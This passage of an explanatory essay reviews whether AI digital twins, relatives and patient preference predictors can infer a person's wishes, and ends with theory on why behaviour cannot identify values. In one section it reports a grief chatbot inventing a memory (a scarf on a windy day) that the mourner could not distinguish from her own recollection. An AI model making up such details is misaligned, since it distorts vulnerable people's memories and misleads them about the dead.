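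Some of this is unavoidable. If a model knows only someone's profile, its best guess is the typical answer for that profile. But the models' guesses were worse than that. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical answer with a simple statistical formula, and its predictions correlated with people's actual answers at 0.44. The formula had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions. Still, the profiles clearly contained more information about individuals than the models used.

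The models also relied too heavily on values. Values accounted for 37% of the profile's power to predict people's answers, but 53% of its power to predict Gemini's answers and 70% for GPT-5-mini's. Both models gave most weight to whichever attribute sounded most like the question. For example, they used how much someone valued following rules to predict whether that person thought children should learn obedience, and they exaggerated how much people's views on obedience differed.

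Even a perfect reading of Vera's values wouldn't be enough to predict her choices. A twin that correctly represents her as caring about tradition may predict that she would want a traditional funeral, a traditional Christmas dinner and a traditional doctor, when she might want only the first two. Asking the twin repeatedly wouldn't expose the problem, because its answers hardly vary. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, the variation between its answers was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. A consistent answer from the twin is weak evidence that Vera would agree.

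Digital twins can also drift towards the average when they have the person's own writing. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users, about 870 words per user, and had them fill in a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as each user. Reading the posts helped for some combinations of model and trait, but not reliably, and longer texts didn't consistently reduce the errors.

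GPT-4's average error for openness hides large differences between users. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models were off by an average of only 0.47 without reading anything by the user, presumably because most of these users were very open and so were the models' default answers. These are old models and short texts, so newer twins may well do better. The pattern is still a bad sign for people with unusual values, such as a woman unusually attached to tradition, because they most need a model to capture how they differ from others.

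### Taking a person's views to a new topic

In most of these tests, the twin predicts what someone thinks now. A system acting for Vera will also have to predict how she would respond when circumstances change. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 54 people, using 1,742 questions about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules about what people may build where).

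Each person filled in a questionnaire and then explained their views to a chatbot, which asked 8 to 20 questions. The researchers tested current beliefs by asking a model questions such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to cameras. They tested new situations by describing a change, such as keeping the footage for only two days, and asking how strongly the person would then support cameras and how much reasons like privacy would matter to them. The researchers counted near misses as correct in the second test.

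The best model was 77.6% accurate on current beliefs, not far below the 84.8% participants scored when they answered again two weeks later. On new situations, the best model scored 68.6%, compared with 85.7% for the participants. Only 13 people contributed to the retest figures, so the exact size of both gaps is uncertain, but the gap on new situations is large. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 58.2%.

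Many of the errors came from predicting that people wouldn't change their minds. On the healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether an opinion would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of a change.

Li and colleagues also varied what the models knew about each person. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o was given | Current beliefs | New situations |
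|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's answers on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |

GPT-4o predicted a person's answers much better when it had their own views on the same topic. With someone else's answers on the topic, accuracy on new situations fell to 39.3%. The person's views on a different topic barely improved predictions of current beliefs and raised accuracy on new situations by only about five points. GPT-4o seems to have been matching questions to similar statements. If it had worked out the person's values from what they said about healthcare, it should have been able to use them for questions about cameras.

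Healthcare, cameras and zoning may involve such different values that nobody could have done much better. Li and colleagues didn't test whether human judges could. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at applying a person's values to new topics. Until someone shows that they are, a twin's success on familiar subjects is poor evidence that it understands what the person cares about.

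### Which records help

More material on the same subject often adds little. When Li and colleagues used the full interview instead of five answers, the model's accuracy on current beliefs rose by about five points, which could be chance in a sample this small. Its accuracy on new situations changed by no more than one point. The full interview gave better predictions than any smaller amount for only 2 of the 54 participants on each topic. Most of the accuracy came from a few decisive reasons, which people often gave early, and later material sometimes made the model more confident in wrong answers.

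Covering many subjects seems to improve predictions more than covering one at length. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, probably because the remaining fifth still touched on many parts of the person's life. Interviews were better for questions about work, background, religion and well-being, and surveys were better for attitudes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

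How people phrase things appears to matter less than what they say. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered performance by less than one point, and Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Kinzinger and Hartmann found some evidence against this, since their twins were more accurate with people's original answers than with a narrative summary. A summary can leave out a detail that a later question depends on, so Vera's system should keep the originals and search them.

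*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that the gains from retrieving relevant answers were larger than the differences between models. Even with retrieval, the digital twins matched the overall spread of people's answers better than they matched any one person's.

A short self-description may make a model sound much more like the person without making its answers much more accurate. In Park and colleagues' study, the paragraphs participants wrote about themselves predicted their survey answers no better than their demographics did. For the Big Five traits, the paragraphs did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.73 for demographics, while interviews reached 0.83.

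Nearly all the records that helped in these studies were answers to a researcher's questions. Vera left emails, a diary and bank statements. The closest test of such material used Facebook posts, and the benefits were patchy. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, and mention earlier work in which a log of someone's everyday computer use helped predict their later behaviour. Past behaviour might be especially useful for predicting decisions about money, where interviews failed. Vera must have had letters from dozens of charities over twenty years. Her record of which ones she answered and how much she sent would probably be a better guide to where the forty pounds should go than another hundred pages of diary about the ward.

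## Who predicts better when the person can no longer be asked, relatives or an AI?

Suppose Vera catches pneumonia, and her doctors need to know whether she would want a breathing machine. She left no instructions, so they ask her brother, whom doctors would call her *surrogate*. Hospitals face this problem so often that researchers have long tested how well relatives predict a patient's choices, and they have recently begun to test software too.

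### Substituted judgment

Most American states direct doctors to a surrogate when a patient can't make their own decisions (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Surrogates are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. Vera's brother may want her kept alive no matter what, but his job is to work out what she would have chosen.

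An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a surrogate predicted their wishes correctly, so researchers recruit people who can still answer and ask them about situations in which they couldn't. In one scenario, a major stroke has left them in a coma, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. They say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and their surrogate separately predicts the answer.

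*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, combined 16 studies of this kind. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who hadn't. Doctors were even less accurate in several studies.

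Surprisingly, discussion didn't help, though at least one study found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were substantially more accurate. A study this small doesn't outweigh the larger review, but it is a reason not to dismiss discussion altogether.

Discussing end-of-life wishes may raise relatives' confidence more than their accuracy. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that couples who had talked about the end of life were more confident of deciding correctly, but warned that talking might not make them more accurate. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 people over 50 in Switzerland, more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, but only 35% to 81% of their answers were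 correct, depending on the question. People who felt sure were right more often than the others, so a system should give a relative's confidence some weight, but not much.

In one study, relatives also did an inadequate job of predicting a person's general priorities at the end of life, as opposed to their choices about particular treatments. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, tested 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, and parents and children, using participants' rankings of 47 statements about the end of life.

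### Relatives' own wishes

Surrogates seem to consult their own wishes when they predict someone else's. In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates what the patient would want and what they themselves would want in the same situation. The predictions resembled the surrogates' own wishes more than the patients' wishes. Yet surrogates who projected their own wishes onto the patient were right more often than those who didn't.

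Projection works here because people's wishes are fairly similar. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If the other 25% would want this, two Americans picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), so a surrogate who reported his own wish would usually be right, even about a stranger. If he always gave the majority answer instead, he would be right 75% of the time.

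Suppose Vera's brother would want the breathing machine himself but predicts that she wouldn't. Fagerlin's result suggests that such predictions are, on average, less accurate than those that match the relative's own wishes, even though they may seem more trustworthy because the relative has set those wishes aside. The system would need to know why her brother thinks she differs from him.

Surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner, rather than from misjudging what the partner wanted.

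### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Relatives' 68% accuracy looks much less impressive compared with what a stranger could achieve using a simple rule. Shalowitz and colleagues based such a rule on published opinion polls. It predicts that any patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. Many scenarios didn't give a probability, so in those cases the rule relied on whether the description sounded hopeful.

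In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule, which gives the same answer for everyone in the same condition, predicted patients' choices correctly 78.5% of the time. Surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were correct 78.4% of the time. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation.

Relatives may know something about the individual even if they score the same as a rule. The table shows how this could happen with an invented example of 100 patients facing the same decision, of whom 78 would refuse treatment and 22 would accept it.

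| | Right about the 78 who would refuse | Right about the 22 who would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Relatives | 67 | 11 | 78 |

The rule is wrong about every patient with an unusual wish. The relatives make more mistakes about ordinary patients but recognise half of the unusual ones, so only the relatives have any distinctive accuracy. We can't tell from the published totals whether real relatives are like this. If they are, replacing them with the rule would leave average accuracy unchanged but make predictions much worse for patients with unusual wishes.

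### Predictors built from data

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed turning this approach into a tool called a *patient preference predictor*. It would use large surveys to link people's treatment wishes with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and estimate what a particular patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues had given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, he probably would too.

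*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. Georg Starke and colleagues developed it with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and its average accuracy reached 70.6%. Relatives are usually about as accurate, but the questions were different, so the comparison is loose.

Many ethicists object to these tools, even accurate ones. If doctors withhold a breathing machine from Vera because most retired nurses would refuse one, they are acting on other people's wishes, and Vera might have had her own reasons for wanting it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a response they first proposed in 2024. Their *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material from or about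 the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and interviews. They present it as an aid to families and doctors, who would still make the decision.

Earp and colleagues consider Starke's predictor an early system related to the P4. It is evidence that software can match surrogates, but it learned from a population survey rather than a patient's own writing, so it doesn't show whether personal records would help. Earp and colleagues also cite the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would far exceed most surrogates. But that 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers. The surrogates' 68% was not adjusted this way, so the two figures aren't comparable. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of the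 P4, so its accuracy could not be compared with that of relatives.

### Learning from a patient's own answers

A predictor could learn from a patient's answers to medical dilemmas similar to the decisions it will have to predict, rather than from old emails. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool in development that uses structured scenarios to find out how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, shift with circumstances. The patient has to take part before they lose the ability to decide. Vera never did anything like this, and a diary and twenty years of bank statements are much poorer training material.

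Experiments suggest that a person's answers to similar questions hold a good deal of information, but that language models don't always use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people chose who should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices did little to improve predictions of the rest. A much simpler program, a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices, got 82% right, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided.

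In another experiment, described in Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the treatment choices of 50 simulated patients after seeing a sample of earlier choices. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that such results come from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, so it is unclear whether a model can predict how one patient's preferences differ from the others'.

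### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues that a model trained on someone's records is the wrong tool, whatever the records contain. Marchegiani imagines a woman called Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. If Alice survives on life support, she will be completely paralysed.

Suppose Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But a search of her messages would find the remark itself, with its date, its recipient and the serious conversation it came from. Fine-tuning discards most of this context, so the family would be better off reading the message.

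Now suppose that Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 will still produce an answer, based on what its underlying model learned from millions of other people. A population-based predictor makes the same kind of guess, but here the family may think the answer is based on Alice's own writing. They have no reliable way to tell the difference, and it is especially hard if the answer imitates her style.

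The third case is the most realistic. Alice spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often said that she agreed. She had recently confided to a friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to output whichever view appears most often in its training data, which here is the one Alice had begun to doubt.

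She proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the records and show the family and doctors the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment, with the date and source of each. If it found nothing, it could return nothing. One drawback is that a search for Vera's medical wishes could show her brother private messages she never meant him to see.

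Marchegiani's criticisms of fine-tuning are convincing, but they don't apply to every model that makes predictions. A program could retrieve the relevant passages, give them to a language model with their dates and recipients, and ask for a prediction that cites them. Marchegiani objects that years of someone's records wouldn't fit into a model's prompt, but her own retriever solves that problem by finding the few passages that matter. In an example from Earp and colleagues, the prediction would say that John probably wouldn't want to be kept alive unable to communicate, and cite a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. The family could then check the email and disagree with the conclusion.

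### From values to an unstated wish

Earp and colleagues' paper, published a month before Marchegiani's, contains a good answer to the dilemma. They want the P4 to infer the "underlying preference structure" behind what a person said and apply it to a situation the person never discussed. Records can therefore be useful even if they don't state a preference. Vera may have written a great deal about what made her life worth living without ever mentioning breathing machines.

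Marchegiani counts remarks about religion or risk as relevant evidence. She wants a retrieval system to find them and the family to interpret them. But that leaves the difficult step, inferring what Vera would choose from what she cared about, to relatives, who predict wrongly about a third of the time.

Her own illustration shows how hard it is to avoid this step. It lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that Alice might want treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not. Neither is about life support. Sorting them requires an assumption about what religious people and organ donors tend to want, which is the kind of guess the retriever was meant to avoid.

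Whether the inference works depends a lot on how general the value is. Knowing that Vera cares about tradition hardly helps predict whether she would want the breathing machine. She might follow her church's teaching, defer to her family, or prefer to die without machines, as her grandparents did. The results for digital twins also give reason for caution, because models tended to rely too heavily on whichever value sounded relevant and tended to gain little from a person's opinions on another topic.

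A system can infer much more from a more specific attitude. The rule that matched the surrogates considered only whether the patient would end up able to reason, remember and communicate. For most people, whether they would want a treatment evidently depends in large part on the condition they expect to be in afterwards. Suppose Vera wrote, after sitting with her mother through her last weeks, that a life in which she recognised nobody would be no life at all. That remark bears on breathing machines, feeding tubes and resuscitation, even if it mentions none of them. Her system should look for statements about which outcomes she could accept before reasoning from her ranking of benevolence and security.

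Some direct evidence also suggests that hearing about values helps. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, listed in the dementia review, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who hadn't. The study was small, and the discussion may have included fairly specific remarks about treatment, but the result still suggests that surrogates can use information less specific than a stated preference.

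Earp and colleagues think the P4 should sometimes depart from the choice a person would actually make. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip they need to go on living as they wish, and the P4 should recommend the drip. This seems right, but it undermines the usual test of accuracy. Earp and colleagues propose to validate a P4 by asking people about hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with its predictions. A P4 that correctly recommended the drip would score worse on this test than one that predicted the refusal.

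### Patients change their minds

Even a perfect account of what a patient wanted last year may be wrong about what they want now. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients who had stated their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes at some point.

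Earlier reviews had concluded that such wishes were stable, but they drew on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed their wishes was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. This is partly because asking more often gives researchers more chances to detect a change. The figures therefore don't mean that half of all patients want something different from what they wanted a month ago.

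These changes limit how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose 70% of patients give the same yes-or-no answer when asked again several months later. If the other 30% have changed their minds, someone who knew every patient's earlier answer would still be wrong about 30% of their current wishes. If patients are instead wavering around a usual answer, someone who always predicted that answer could be right about 82% of the time, because a patient who gives her usual answer 82% of the time will repeat her previous answer on about 70% of retests. A relative's 68%, or a model's 70%, may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

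Some changes in patients' wishes are predictable, since Murali and colleagues found that wishes shifted with health, mood and understanding of prognosis. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to change their preference to dying at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A system could take account of this by checking what Vera had believed about her health when she wrote something, and whether it was still true.

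Murali and colleagues found that goals such as living longer or avoiding pain changed about as often as preferences for specific treatments. Earp and colleagues' approach seems to require such goals to stay the same even when views on particular treatments change. Broader values like tradition or benevolence seem to be more stable, at least in people who aren't seriously ill, but they are also the least helpful for deciding whether to use a breathing machine.

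### Speaking for the dead

After a person dies, no one can check a prediction against their current wishes, and relatives are often the only judges of whether an AI has represented the person well. In 2025, when an Arizona court sentenced the man who killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the killer and spoke of forgiveness. Software generated the face and voice, but his sister wrote the words. She may have known exactly what he would have said. The words were still her prediction, much like one a surrogate makes for a patient, and they weren't more accurate because they convinced people who loved him.

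Chatbots that imitate the dead raise the same problem. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people chat with GPT-4 versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person and another spoke about them. The versions were based only on a short description of the person's character and way of talking, which the mourner had given the researchers.

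The mourners cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One woman overlooked Spanish phrases that her grandmother would never have used. Another participant was moved by the chatbot's question, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", and wondered where it had come from. People also asked the chatbots for things they had never known about the person, so they could not tell whether the answers were true.

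Relatives can apparently be strict judges of how someone talked. One man's chatbot described his stepfather's background correctly but opened with a greeting that his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A system that copied Vera's phrasing from twenty years of emails would easily sound right to her relatives, even if it was wrong about her wishes.

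Relatives may also approve of what a chatbot says because of a memory it has just given them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Fudan University interviewed 26 mourners who had each chatted for at least a month with an AI version of someone they had lost. One woman showed a chatbot a photograph of herself with her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". If Vera's brother spent a month talking to her digital twin, his later account of her might come partly from the twin, and his agreement with it would then be very weak evidence that the twin was accurate.

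A better test would use decisions that Vera actually made. The system could try to predict a past choice, such as whether she agreed to an operation ten years ago, using only what she had written before then. Her brother could predict it too, if he didn't already know the answer. Comparing their predictions for a few dozen such decisions would show more about which of them to trust than asking him whether the twin sounded like his sister.

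## Why can behaviour alone not settle what someone values?

Suppose Vera visited her mother every Sunday for fifteen years, until her mother died. She may have gone because she loved her mother's company, because she thought a daughter ought to, because her brother would have blamed her for staying away, or out of a habit she regretted. A system could have predicted every visit from her routine without identifying which explanation was true.

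The explanations matter now because Vera's aunt has written to ask whether someone could bring Vera to see her on Sundays. If Vera visited her mother out of family duty, the system should probably arrange the visits to her aunt. If she went to avoid blame, it has little reason to, because nobody would blame her for not visiting after a stroke. If she regretted the habit, it should leave her Sundays free. If she went because she loved her mother, the system can infer little about whether she would want to see her aunt.

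### Working backwards from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, computer scientists try to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each outcome or action, and a program learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

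Economists have long worked on the same problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They often want to predict how people will respond to something new. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data couldn't show what a lower tax would do, so researchers inferred what car owners wanted and used that to calculate how they would respond to one. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh things such as traffic, distance and hills, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

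Any such method needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. The simplest model is that people always do what is best by their own lights. A popular alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

probability of an action ∝ exp(*β* × *Q*)

Here *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If *β* is 1 and Vera visited on 73% of Sundays, visiting was worth about one point more to her than staying at home. If she visited on 99%, it was worth about 4.6 points more. But if she never missed a Sunday, her behaviour shows that visiting was worth more to her, but not how much more.

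A person's lapses can therefore be informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning what is best for them. If we assume only that their choices become about as good as the best ones over time, their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation but nothing else about their preferences.

### A definition of identifiability

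Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a way to state the problem exactly. Let *f*(*R*) stand for all the evidence of a given kind that a person with reward function *R* would ever produce. For Vera, this could be what she would do in every situation she might have met before her stroke. Her reward function is *identifiable* from this evidence if no other reward function would have produced it:

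*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) only when *R*₁ = *R*₂

A person's reward function is only *partially identifiable* if several reward functions would have produced the same evidence. Even unlimited evidence then narrows the possibilities to a set, but can't show which one is hers.

This ambiguity doesn't always matter. Let *g*(*R*) be whatever the system needs to work out, such as the best way for Vera to spend a Sunday. The evidence is good enough if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*.

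### Ambiguity that is often harmless

If a behavioural model requires only that people never choose a worse option, a reward function that gives everything the same number can explain any behaviour. Under that reward function, visiting her mother and staying in bed would both be among the best things Vera could do. Boltzmann rationality rules this out, because under that model someone indifferent to everything would choose at random.

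Doubling every reward, or adding five to each, usually doesn't change which choices are best. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Give each state of affairs *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* as follows:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

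The *discount factor* *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose we ignore it and set Φ to 10 at Vera's mother's house and 0 everywhere else. Vera then gains ten extra points when she arrives and loses ten when she leaves, so the total for each round trip stays the same. We can't tell from her visits whether she was overjoyed to arrive and miserable to leave, or calm throughout. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so a system that only has to plan Vera's Sundays can ignore the shaping.

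We can learn even less from behaviour about how good a person's life is overall. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves, for one standard model of noisy choice, that we can assign any total value to each situation and still find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to much more general environments. It also finds that behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping, apart from situations that never arise.

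Other ambiguities do harm when circumstances change. Suppose Vera's mother was awake for half of the visits and asleep for the rest. Vera might have valued a visit at 10 if her mother was awake and 0 if she was asleep, or at 5 either way. Or she might have liked to sit quietly beside her sleeping mother, and valued a visit at 0 if her mother was awake and 10 if she was asleep. A visit is worth 5 on average in all three cases, so if staying at home was worth 3, Vera would always have gone. But if her mother later slept through nine visits in ten, the averages would become 1, 5 and 9, and Vera would stop going only in the first case.

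Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, an inferred reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could lead to almost any choice wherever the odds of those outcomes have changed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for all the standard behavioural models. The ambiguity is harmless while the system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. Vera's life after the stroke is a new environment in almost every respect.

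### The planner and the reward

Everything so far assumes that the system knows how Vera turned her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), in which *R* is the reward function and *p* is a *planner*, meaning whatever turns wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and bad habits. If π is the person's complete behaviour, a pair fits the evidence when

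*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if we pair it with the right planner, meaning the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any reward function *R*, we can choose a planner that ignores *R* and outputs the observed behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of what a person wants.

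Three of the pairs that fit Vera's behaviour are particularly easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward function | Why Vera visits her mother |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the most reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants to |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the least reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | It is what she least wants, and she always does what she least wants |
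| Built-in: does what Vera does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and visits anyway |

More observation can't help to choose between these pairs, because π already covers what Vera would do in every possible situation, and all three pairs predict it correctly.

A cautious system can't find a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. A policy's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Whatever a policy gains under *R* it loses under −*R*, so its regrets under the two add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable rewards. At least one of them must therefore be half that difference or more, and the full difference is the worst possible regret under either function.

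### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the truth

Two of these explanations are absurd, and scientists normally dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complicated an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. A program that contains Vera's true planner and reward function needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce her behaviour. The shortest program for her behaviour is therefore hardly longer than the shortest program for the true pair.
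2. A program that produces her behaviour needs only a short extra instruction to produce any of the three pairs in the table.
3. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the true one, and may be much simpler.

The same reasoning applies to a more disturbing pair, which reverses both Vera's true planner and her true reward function. This explanation is as detailed as the true one but wrong about everything she cared about. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

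A strict preference for the shortest program might still favour the truth here, but not by much. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit of length. If the reversal added three bits, the system would favour the true pair by eight to one, leaving an 11% chance that Vera hated everything she seemed to love. No further observation would reduce that chance.

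Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is far more complicated than the absurd ones. An accurate planner would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. None of the absurd pairs needs information about which choices were mistakes.

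The conjecture is open to doubt. People's wants and biases produce their behaviour, so the true pair, however long, might be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Physicists still rely on simplicity, even though a "law" that lists every event would also explain the universe. If the absurd pairs needed a few hundred extra bits, simplicity would reject them decisively. The reversed pair is harder to rule out because reversing a pair adds so little length, and it is enough to show that a system needs a reason other than simplicity to believe that people tend to pursue what they want.

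### The Sunday visits

Nobody would seriously propose that Vera always did what she least wanted. The more realistic explanations of her visits raise the same problem in a milder form:

| Explanation | What she wanted | How she chose |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Time with her mother | She did what served this |
| Duty | To do what a daughter should | She did what served this |
| Fear of blame | To avoid her brother's reproaches | She did what served this |
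| Regretted habit | To have Sundays to herself | She repeated what she had done the week before |

Love, duty and fear of blame differ only in the reward function, so the right situation could distinguish between them. If she visited out of fear of blame, we would expect her to stop when her brother was abroad for a year and nobody would know whether she went. If she visited out of duty, she might stay at home when he offered to go in her place, provided she thought the duty was that someone should visit. If she visited out of love, we would expect her to go in both cases.

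If Vera visits out of a habit she regrets, then both her values and her planner, the process that turns values into actions, differ from what they would be if she visited out of love. No situation is sure to reveal such a habit. If she kept visiting while her brother was away, the reason could be love or a habit strong enough to survive his absence. Whatever we observe next, some strength of habit would explain it.

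Changes in behaviour are just as ambiguous. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may have forced the machine to act against its wishes, freed it to follow them, or changed them. Suppose Vera's visits began after a quarrel with her brother. He might have bullied her into giving up her Sundays, removed whatever had stopped her from seeing her mother, or persuaded her to care about something new.

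### People who change their minds as time passes

Some departures from perfect rationality are well understood, so a system might be able to correct for them. Most work in this field assumes *exponential discounting*, in which a reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*ᵗ of its full value. Extensive research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which that reward counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value. Unlike exponential discounters, hyperbolic discounters can abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

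*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. With *k* = 1, joining and exercising looks worthwhile in advance (−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1). At the gym, the effort is immediate and exercising no longer looks worthwhile (−16 + 30/2 = −1). A "resolute" person exercises anyway, a "naïve" one joins but then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one predicts this and never joins.

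Suppose Vera's bank records show that she paid for a gym she never used. Even if someone told the system that she was naïve in this sense and exactly how she discounted the future, it couldn't determine whether she would have wanted help to exercise. The first column below uses Skalse and Abate's numbers, and the second is an invented alternative.

| | She wanted to be fit | She liked being a member |
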